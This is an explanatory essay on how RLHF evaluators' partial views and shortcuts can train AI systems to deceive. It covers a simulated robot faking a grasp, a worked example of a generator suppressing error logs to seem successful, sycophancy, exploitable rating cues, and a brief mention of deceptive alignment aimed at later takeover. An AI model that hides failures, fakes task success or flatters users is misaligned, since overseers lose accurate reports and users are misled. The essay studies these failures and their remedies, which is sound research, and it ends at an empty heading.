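# When AI outputs deceive: locating the failure in the evaluator or in the model

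## How human ratings shape a model, and what the argument claims

Researchers call it AI deception when an AI system regularly leads people into false beliefs. For example, a chatbot may agree with whatever its user already thinks, or a coding assistant may report a repair that it never made. Many of these systems learn partly from human judgement. People compare or score outputs, and training makes the kinds of output that score well more common. Several researchers have concluded that some of the deception starts with this judging. If people approve outputs that only look right, training will produce more of them.

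In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system a task without writing the goal in code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better, and the system learned from the answers. About 900 answers were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also reported a failure that appears repeatedly in later literature. The developers wanted another simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it from that angle. The evaluators took this for a grasp and rewarded it. The developers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene,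 which made depth easier to judge.

### From ratings to behaviour

Developers now train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is based on the 2017 method. The generator is the AI model that produces the outputs, and the evaluator is the person or automated system that judges them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a three-step process that, for a chatbot, usually begins with a generator that has already learned from a large body of text.

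At the start, evaluators see samples of the generator's output, often two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. In the 2017 experiments, most evaluators were contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically spent three to five seconds on a pair of clips, each one or two seconds long. They could also call a tie or click "can't tell". Their instructions were to decide only on "events you actually witness in the clip".

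Training needs far more judgements than people can supply. Christiano and colleagues collected ratings on less than 1% of what their systems did. A second model, the reward model, therefore learns to predict the ratings, and it does this by giving every output a number. The link between numbers and choices is the same idea as in the Elo ratings of chess players. If clips A and B have total scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

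exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Christiano and colleagues accounted only for random human error, assuming that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors add noise to the scores without biasing them, but an error that most evaluators share does bias them, because the fitting procedure cannot distinguish it from a preference. If people keep choosing the clip in which the hand covers the ball, the reward model will give high scores to covering the ball.

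In the optimisation step, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the generator from drifting too far from its starting point, and they can repeat the cycle with fresh ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as still the dominant method of its kind, although alternatives such as direct preference optimisation are becoming more popular. These alternatives train the generator on the human choices without a separate reward model, so they depend on those choices just as much. In the basic form of either method, nobody checks an output against the facts unless an evaluator happens to do so.

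### Three rewards that can come apart

It helps to have names for what people want, what they approve and what training actually optimises. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities:

- The true reward measures what the developers really want, such as whether an answer is correct. Finding it out usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale.
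- The human rating is what developers can collect in practice, usually from individuals working against the clock.
- The training reward is the cheap automatic imitation of the human rating, usually a reward model.

For the robot hand, the true reward is whether the fingers hold the ball. The human rating is the rater's choice of the clip that looks more like a grasp, and the training reward is the reward model's prediction of that choice.

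Each quantity stands in for the one above it and inherits its faults. The training reward can diverge from the human rating, but people tend to notice when it does. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the developers meant it to measure, but anyone who read the summaries could reject them. A gap between the human rating and the true reward is more dangerous because people approve of the bad output and so have no reason to reject it, as happened with the hand.

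Wen and colleagues predict that RLHF will tend to create this second, hidden gap. If the reward model has learned the evaluators' weaknesses, a generator that exploits the reward model may fool the evaluators too, and approval will rise without any rise in correctness. They later tested this with paid evaluators. The prediction could fail, because the generator's scores during training come from the reward model and never from the people themselves, so a trick that works on the reward model might not work on people.

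### What counts as deception

Whether the robot hand deceived anybody depends on the definition. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is functional. It is based on what a system regularly does to people's beliefs and what its training promoted, and it does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. The robot hand meets this definition. In the published version of their paper, Park and colleagues point out that the robot never touched the ball and had no awareness of a human evaluator, and they attribute the deception to the structure of the training environment. They also concede that "systematic" is subjective and that they use the definition more as a guide than as a strict standard.

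*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) presents a definition of deception common in philosophy: the deceiver must have an intention or goal, and someone else must have a false belief. Misleading a person by accident is therefore not deception. By this definition, the hand probably deceived nobody, and we would need evidence about what goes on inside a chatbot before calling it deceptive.

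The functional definition suits an inquiry into evaluators because it allows an output to count as deceptive before anyone knows what produced it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the definition works for classifying risks but is too coarse to identify what caused the behaviour. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who adopt the definition in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give an example that shows this difficulty. A chatbot falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The chatbot may lack the information and have filled the gap with plausible text. It may have learned from RLHF to agree with what users seem to believe. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The output is identical in all three cases, and only the RLHF explanation places the evaluator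 early in the chain of causes.

### The argument, in a weak and a strong form

The case against the evaluator draws on several of these papers. Put as premises, it runs:

1. Training raises a generator's score on a training reward, and that reward imitates the judgements of evaluators.
2. Evaluators see part of the evidence and rely on shortcuts, so they sometimes judge a wrong or misleading output to be right. These false acceptances follow a pattern, in that the same features win approval again and again.
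3. The reward model learns the pattern and gives high scores to outputs with those features.
4. Misleading outputs with those features are sometimes easier for the generator to reach than good outputs, and training then makes them more common.
5. The finished generator therefore induces false beliefs regularly, as a result of pursuing approval, and by the functional definition it deceives.

Premises 2 and 4 are the most open to doubt. Premise 2 holds only if evaluators tend to err in the same direction, since scattered errors largely cancel out. Premise 4 holds only if the model can readily learn to produce the misleading output. The robot learned to put its hand in front of the camera because that was easier than grasping the ball. Whether a language model can learn to sound right more easily than to be right is an open question that has to be settled for each task. The conclusion extends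 to ordinary users only if they share the evaluators' blind spots. That seems likely when both are lay readers in a hurry, and much less likely when the user is a specialist who checks the output.

People draw a weak claim and a strong claim from this. The weak claim is that evaluator weaknesses are one cause of deceptive outputs. The robot hand example establishes this for at least one system, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that RLHF rewards what looks good to a person who sees only part of what happened. The strong claim is that evaluator weaknesses are the main cause of AI deception, and that remedies should therefore target the evaluator.

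In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues made an early claim similar to the strong claim. They collected about 60 cases of AI systems that satisfied a goal as literally stated but not as intended, and they blamed the way people had specified the task, not the learning algorithm. Their cases include the robot hand, but also a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over. A formula set that reward, so no evaluator misjudged anything. Selection of this kind will exploit any faulty measure, human or not, so their work supports a claim about designers and their set-ups, of which the evaluator is only one part.

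Other evidence counts more directly against the strong claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's policy brief *AI Deception* lists badly designed rewards as one source of deception, alongside strategic advantage, incentives to avoid correction or shutdown, and patterns in the training data. Casper and colleagues note that sycophancy, which is endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unsound, already occurs in models trained without RLHF, and they say it is unclear how much RLHF contributes to it.

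The strong claim also conflates the cause of deception with its remedy. Even if evaluators' mistakes were the main cause, the best remedy could lie elsewhere. OpenAI's white lines, for example, improved the image without changing the evaluators. Casper and colleagues think better RLHF can solve the problem of an evaluator's partial view, but they consider people's capacity to be misled a fundamental problem, meaning that fully solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. If they are right, trying to fix some of the evaluator's weaknesses is a poor way to reduce deception, however much deception those weaknesses cause.

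### Causing a failure and answering for it

The claim that evaluators' mistakes cause deceptive outputs means that the generator would have turned out differently with better judgements, not that the evaluators are to blame. The people who approved the robot hand judged the picture they had. Casper and colleagues observe that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to take less care. Coyne lists the decisions that belong to the designers: who does the rating, what instructions they get, how to check the ratings and how to combine them when people disagree. Most of the moral responsibility for a predictable mistake seems to lie with whoever made those decisions and could have foreseen the mistake.

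Coyne's paper also raises the question of whether a rating can be wrong at all. On his account, evaluators may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. If a representative group has the authority to decide how blunt a chatbot should be, its decision cannot be a false acceptance, because there is no separate standard to judge it against. But evaluators can be wrong about whether a hand is holding a ball, because that is a question of fact. The argument about evaluators is strongest for questions like this, and it weakens as the questions become matters of taste or policy.

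### Four places where failure can enter

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the model that generates the outputs. It helps to divide the feedback problems further, into what evaluators see and how they judge it, because the remedies differ. A failure could then be in the evidence, the judgement, the reward learning or the model itself.

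The robot hand was a failure of evidence. The evaluators had one camera view with few cues to depth, so even a careful evaluator could easily have made the same choice. If a second camera had shown the gap between hand and ball, and the evaluators, at a few seconds a pair, had not looked at it, that would have been a failure of judgement. Such failures can also happen without time pressure. Casper and colleagues cite a study of machine-written summaries in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors. The border between evidence and judgement is not sharp, however, because evidence that a person has no time or attention to take in might as well be missing.

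Reward learning can fail even when the evaluators have done nothing wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. No evaluator had preferred this behavior; the comparisons came from early play and did not cover what the system went on to do.

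Finally, the source may be the model itself. A generator can repeat falsehoods from its initial training text before any evaluator has rated its outputs. Lang and colleagues also mention a hypothetical case, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system convinces people that it shares their aims while it plans a later takeover. A well-informed evaluator might catch either kind of output, but both can arise without any mistake by an evaluator.

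## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The people who approved the robot hand had a single camera angle. Evaluators of today's AI systems often lack evidence because they don't look at much of the work. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a coding assistant may run commands whose logs fill thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. They assume an evaluator who is otherwise better than any real person. This evaluator has fixed values and a considered view of what might lie behind the evidence, and makes only random mistakes when choosing. Any failure in their model therefore comes from the missing evidence and how the evaluator fills it in.

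### What RLHF maximises under a partial view

In the model, a task is a sequence of states, written s, such as the successive conditions of a computer during an installation. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the true return, G(s). The generator sees the states, but the evaluator sees only observations, o, such as the lines of a log. Several sequences can produce the same log, so the evaluator needs a belief, B(s|o), which is the probability they assign to sequence s after seeing o.

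The evaluator values a log at the average true return of the sequences that could lie behind it, weighted by this belief. That average is the perceived return of whatever really happened:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here O(s) means the observations that sequence s produces. The chance that the evaluator prefers one log to another depends on the difference in their perceived return, through the same kind of formula that turns reward scores into predicted choices.

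Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of what happened, but they are based only on what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator saw everything, unlimited comparisons would reveal the true return of every sequence up to an added constant, and the constant would not affect which behaviour is best. When the evaluator sees only part of what happened, the same procedure recovers the perceived return instead.

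The generator's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average perceived return. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. In this account, the reward model copies the evaluator's ratings perfectly, leaving only the hidden gap between the rating and the true reward.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

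The evaluator's error about a sequence can go in either direction:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A generator can gain approval by making the evaluator overestimate its work more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each, relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average perceived return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower.

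Overjustification counts as a failure even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work, instead of fifteen minutes, gives the advisor a more accurate picture but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem connects these failures to RLHF. They again assume that each state always produces the same observation. They compare an approved policy, which has the highest possible perceived return but not the highest true return, with a best policy, which has the highest true return but not the highest perceived return. Relative to the best policy, the approved policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

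The proof uses the fact that overestimation (E⁺) minus underestimation (E⁻) equals perceived return minus true return, both for each sequence and on average. The approved policy has a higher perceived return than the best policy but a lower true return, so this difference is larger for the approved policy. That policy must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation together with the higher perceived return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower true return is overjustification.

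*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the approved policy's advantage in evaluation error must be at least as large as its loss in true return. The worse a policy is, the more the evaluator's error must favor it for training to select it.

The theorem is conditional. If the best policy also looks best to the evaluator, training can select it however little the evaluator sees. An overestimate also doesn't always mean that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which RLHF selects the best available action even though the evaluator overrates it, and another in which it selects a poor action that the evaluator underrates. The analysis also applies to direct preference optimisation.

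### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with a generator that has to install graphics card drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit that depends on them. The evaluator reads the log. If the generator installs CUDA openly, the log records either success or failure. The generator can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log still records a success but not a failure. Or it can stop after installing the drivers.

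Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns 10 more. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further r points, where r reflects how much the evaluator minds the hiding. The totals are therefore 11 for success, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for an open failure and −4 − r for a hidden one.

Now suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the generator stopped, or it tried, failed and hid the error. The evaluator gives the hidden failure probability p_hide, so the perceived return of the silent log is

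(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide × (5 + r).

An open failure scores −4. Hiding therefore pays as long as 1 − p_hide × (5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the comparison, because success looks the same with or without the trick. With r = 1, the model is better off hiding errors until p_hide reaches 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still values it at −3.8, slightly above the −4 for an honest error message. If the evaluator minds hiding more, the threshold falls to 50% at r = 5 and to 20% at r = 20.

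The table shows the averages when the installation succeeds half the time, p_hide is 0.5 and r is 1.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA and log openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Open logging is the best policy, and hiding has a true return half a point lower. But the evaluator overestimates the return of hiding by 1.5 points on average, so hiding looks best and RLHF selects it.

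Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, with different values of r and p_hide. The generator switched from hiding to open logging exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment does not measure how suspicious real people are, because the evaluator was a program with a fixed p_hide.

### When suspicion does not help

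The generator logs openly once p_hide is high enough, so making evaluators more suspicious can help, but only if CUDA is worth attempting. With these rewards, that requires a chance of success above one in three. Below that, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but RLHF never selects it at any level of suspicion, as long as success is possible at all. A hidden attempt always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

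A very suspicious evaluator causes a different failure, called overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds 10% of the time, p_hide is 0.9 and r is 1. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the evaluator estimates its value at −4.4 because it reads the silence as a probable cover-up. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, and the generator tries an installation it should have skipped, gaining only a log that shows it hid nothing.

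Another example reverses the meaning of silence in the log. The generator has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records NumPy failures but not successes. A verbose setting also records successes, but it produces a long output that the evaluator dislikes and penalizes by r. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, either the installation succeeded without being recorded or the generator never tried it. The evaluator assigns probability p_default to the unrecorded success.

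If NumPy installs successfully half the time and r is 1, the quiet installation is worth 3.0 points, the verbose one 2.5 and stopping after Python 1.0. The perceived return of stopping is 1 + 5 × p_default, which exceeds the verbose installation's 2.5 when p_default is above 0.3. The generator therefore logs needlessly if the evaluator's trust, p_default, is below 0.3 (overjustification), and if it is above 0.3, the generator skips NumPy and gets credit for a quiet success that never happened (deceptive inflation).

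RLHF never selects the quiet installation at any level of trust, even though it is the best policy. This is because the quiet installation produces a silent log only when it succeeds, while stopping always produces one.

Lang and colleagues show that in some cases no rule for choosing would let evaluators avoid the problem, even one that doesn't average over their beliefs. Suppose a thorough repair is better than a superficial one but occasionally ends in a visible breakdown. The two repairs look identical, so the evaluator's ratings cannot favour the thorough one. If the evaluator rates a repair above a breakdown, training selects the superficial repair, which never breaks down, and if they rate a breakdown higher, training selects the breakdown.

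### Neither intent nor carelessness

Lang and colleagues use the functional definition of deception, so the hiding policy can count as deceptive without any intent. It is enough that the command for discarding errors scored well in training.

This can happen even when the evaluator is careful. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator knows how the environment works and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence. They just don't know the generator's policy. Some tasks begin in a bad state and others in an ordinary one, and the two look the same at first. After a bad start, the generator can collect an extra reward, but doing so reveals the bad start. If the bad start is bad enough, RLHF selects a policy that gives up the reward and leaves the evaluator unsure how the task began.

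The discrepancy disappears if an ideal reasoner also knows the generator's exact policy. Perceived and true return are then equal on average, and the evaluator could give correct feedback without observing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the CUDA example shows why. Once a generator always hides its failures, a silent log always means a hidden failure, and p_hide should be 1. But training changes the generator's behaviour, so a belief that was reasonable at the start can be badly out of date by the end.

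*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about AI systems that answer questions. If an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every such system that performs optimally under all changes of conditions will be dishonest, giving the answer the evaluator would believe even when its own best guess is different.

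Perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty either. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an honest generator and one that predicts the evaluator's judgments can behave identically throughout training, so a training method based only on behaviour may produce either one. This establishes only a risk, and no real system is optimal under all changes of conditions.

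These results support the premise that false acceptances follow a pattern. Evaluators who make the same assumption about what a silent log leaves out can all wrongly approve it, however attentive they are. The results give less support to the premise that misleading outputs are easy for the generator to reach, because the theorem concerns policies that fully maximise perceived return, and in the CUDA example the trick is among the available actions from the start. Real evaluators also take shortcuts in judging what they do see, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model.

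### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

One response is to let evaluators observe more. Lang and colleagues explore another, which changes how the learning system interprets the feedback without changing what evaluators see. If developers know that an evaluator took a silent log to mean that the generator had stopped, they can treat the approval as support for stopping the generator rather than for hiding that it was still running.

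Suppose developers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. They still may not be able to work out what the evaluator wants. Lang and colleagues prove that an alternative return function fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when it has the form

G + G′ + a constant,

where G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible set of observations, and some assignment of rewards to states could produce it. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. The choices settle the true return, up to a constant, only if the ambiguity contains nothing but zero.

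The CUDA example has a dangerous ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the generator suppressed error messages, so only the average value of the two cases can be inferred from the feedback. The true value of each is 11. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 21 for success with suppression and 1 for success without it fit every choice the evaluator makes just as well as the true values, and a generator trained on them will suppress errors. In another example, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

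The NumPy example does not have this problem. The only outcomes the evaluator cannot tell apart are stopping and a quiet success, and the other logs are enough to determine the value of stopping. Developers can then use the rating of the silent log to solve for the value of a quiet success.

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that used the simulated evaluator's true beliefs in four settings, all with r = 1.

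| Setting | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, p_hide = 0.5 | Install, log openly | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, p_hide = 0.9 | Stop after drivers | Install, log openly | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.9 | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.1 | Install quietly | Install, verbose log | Install quietly |

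Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs gave the best policy in three. Only the two NumPy successes follow from the theory. Both CUDA settings are ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck.

### From whole histories to features

The method also requires a probability for every possible sequence of states, given every possible log. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in these probabilities cause only small errors in the inferred return if there is no ambiguity. But they acknowledge that people do not think about complex situations this way, and nobody could write down all these probabilities for a real software project.

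Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace whole histories with features, meaning the properties of an output that the evaluator cares about. Their evaluator gives each feature a value and rates an output by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. The true return is the sum of the values of the features the output actually has.

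In one example, an evaluator rates blocks of code and cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any block, the ratings contain no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities, so a reward that favours vulnerabilities would also fit the ratings.

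If the evaluator also rates a block that seems to have the same features except for a vulnerability they do notice, the difference between the two ratings is the value they place on vulnerabilities. If the learning system has information about which vulnerability the evaluator missed, it can then mark down the block containing it as well. The system can therefore recover the evaluator's values even though the evaluator is as fallible as before.

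More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible output are a weighted combination of features the evaluator believed they saw in the sample. The evaluator can therefore miss some faults, as long as they catch every kind of fault at least some of the time.

Developers do not need the evaluator's exact list of features either. They can use a richer model, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest that large pre-trained AI models could provide one, because their internal activations often encode human concepts in a simple form.

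The hard part is reproducing the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré's ideas include prompting the AI model to read an output as a typical evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. For cases where the evaluator never saw the evidence, they propose a simpler method. Developers would show the reward model only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the ratings, then give it the full record when it scores the generator. Lang and Forré present these ideas as a preliminary proposal and did not test them.

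Modelling beliefs is easiest when developers can list the relevant facts in advance. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) listed such facts for simulated conversations. In a house sale, for example, they measured how far a buyer's beliefs about the house were from its true features. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tested. Li and colleagues object that specifying beliefs by hand does not work for open-ended tasks, where an AI system acts through free-form language and nobody can list beforehand what an evaluator might come to believe.

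## The shortcuts people use to judge AI output

Evaluators also make mistakes about things they can see. Reading an answer closely takes time and checking it takes more, so people rely on evaluator heuristics, which are shortcuts for judging quality or truth. These shortcuts are often reasonable. A confident, well-organised answer from a human writer may well reflect knowledge of the subject, but a language model can produce such an answer without that knowledge. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this problem and concludes that users can mistake stylistic polish for reliability. It adds that people may accept an output unchecked when a task demands more attention than they have.

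### Tone, length and format

Confident wording encourages people to rely on an answer, and models often use it when they are wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in five languages, and prompted them to express how certain they were. About 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for the Llama models.

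Rathi and colleagues then gave bilingual speakers difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the opening words of the model's answer ("I think it's...") and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied heavily on strongly worded openings in every language, and they were more willing to overlook expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. People rely even more on plain answers with no marker of certainty, so removing the strong wording would not solve the problem.

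A model's stated confidence can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 1,364 people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that participants became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's answer, especially when the model also stated its confidence.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. They used the same kind of formula that turns reward scores into predicted choices, with extra terms for differences in presentation. Other things equal, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 11% higher odds of winning for bold text, 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. In an even contest, an 11% rise in the odds raises a reply's chance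 of winning from 50% to about 53%.

These associations are small and may not reflect errors, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may make an answer easier to use. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the site's ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside tests showed no sign that the new ranking measured ability any better. A small preference can still matter in training because a generator can add bold text to every answer.

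AI judges may respond to format more strongly than people do. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was formatted with markdown (simple codes for headings, bold text and lists) and the other was in plain prose. The people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. Four of five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

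### Explanations and citations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, right or wrong, even though an explanation gives them something to check. When the model was wrong and explained itself, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than when it gave no explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

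Part of the problem is that models do not convey their confidence as well as they could. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who had read the models' standard explanations. The models' internal confidence better predicted whether an answer was right, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

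*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises research indicating that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. Which effect occurs presumably depends on whether people open the source.

### Judging who wrote a text

The most detailed study of such cues concerns a different judgement, whether a person or a machine wrote a text. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) collected real profiles from Airbnb, a dating site and a freelancing site, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write similar ones. In six experiments, 4,600 people read a mixture of real and generated profiles.

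In the three main experiments, participants identified the author correctly only 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Paying them for accuracy did not help, and neither did telling them after each rating whether they were right. Despite this low accuracy, participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so Jakesch and colleagues concluded that the participants shared the same mistaken ideas.

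To find these ideas, the researchers asked participants to explain their judgements and had 1,300 other people mark which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then fitted two statistical models to the features of the texts, one to predict which profiles people would take for AI writing and the other to predict which ones AI had written.

| Feature of the profile | Change in odds that people suspected AI | Change in odds that AI wrote it |
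|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No reliable difference |
| Words about family | −9% | No reliable difference |
| Greater length | −10% | No reliable difference |

Nonsense and repetition were good cues that a profile was AI-generated. Grammatical errors, rare word pairs, long words and contractions misled participants, while talk of family and a first-person voice did not indicate whether AI had written the profile. A rule that flagged a profile when at least a third of raters found it nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants. The text contained useful evidence, but participants' reliance on other cues largely cancelled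 out its benefit. This was a failure of judgement, because they had the whole text in front of them.

Jakesch and colleagues next tested whether a machine could exploit these mistakes. They built programs that correctly predicted participants' judgements of new texts about 58% of the time. They then generated a large new batch of profiles and kept the fifth that the programs rated most likely to pass as human. New participants rated a sample of these as human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% for profiles written by people.

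### Why a predictable judgement can be exploited

A program that predicts judgements correctly just 58% of the time can still fool people, because it only needs to find texts that they accept more often than average.

Suppose a model writes a set of profiles, half of which mention family, and people accept 60% of those as human-written but only 40% of the rest. A program that uses only this cue will predict 60% of the judgements correctly. Showing people only the profiles that mention family raises acceptance from 50% to 60%, and selecting for several cues at once can raise it further. If people's mistakes were random, no feature would predict acceptance, and selecting profiles by their features would not raise it.

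The procedure resembles RLHF, with the prediction program in place of the reward model and selection in place of training. Wen and colleagues left open whether a trick that works on a reward model would also work on people. Here it worked on people whose ratings the program had never learned from. The misleading texts were also easy to obtain, since the researchers only had to discard four out of five ordinary outputs.

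The comparison is limited because a profile has no correct answer, so a generator can pass as human mainly by using the cues people rely on. When a question has a correct answer, a generator can also win approval by getting it right. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also old models, and the writing of newer ones probably has different giveaways.

### A default of trust

Some evaluators accept most of what they read, whatever its features. Truth-default theory, from research on lying, holds that people normally assume messages are honest unless something makes them suspicious. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) applied this idea to news. In 918 ratings, 154 participants placed fragments of news on one scale from fake to legitimate and on another from human to machine. On average, they rated human and AI fragments about the same on both scales.

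GPT-4's fragments seemed the most human, averaging 0.20 on a scale where lower scores mean more human. Six other models scored between 0.44 and 0.58. Loth and colleagues attribute this to a "fluency trap", in which readers take fluent writing as a sign of a human author. They present their causal claims as hypotheses for experiments to test. The evidence is thin because they did not measure how fluent the fragments were. The newer GPT-4o scored 0.47, slightly less human than a small model from Mistral.

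They also found distinct groups of judges. Trusting judges tended to rate everything as human and legitimate, while sceptical judges tended to rate everything as machine-made and fake. These groups differ in response bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting everything, but not necessarily in discrimination, the ability to tell good items from bad ones. Loth and colleagues describe the sceptics as relatively immune to GPT-4's fluency, but anyone who calls most things fake will catch more fakes and also make more false rejections, judging right or honest outputs to be wrong.

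### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

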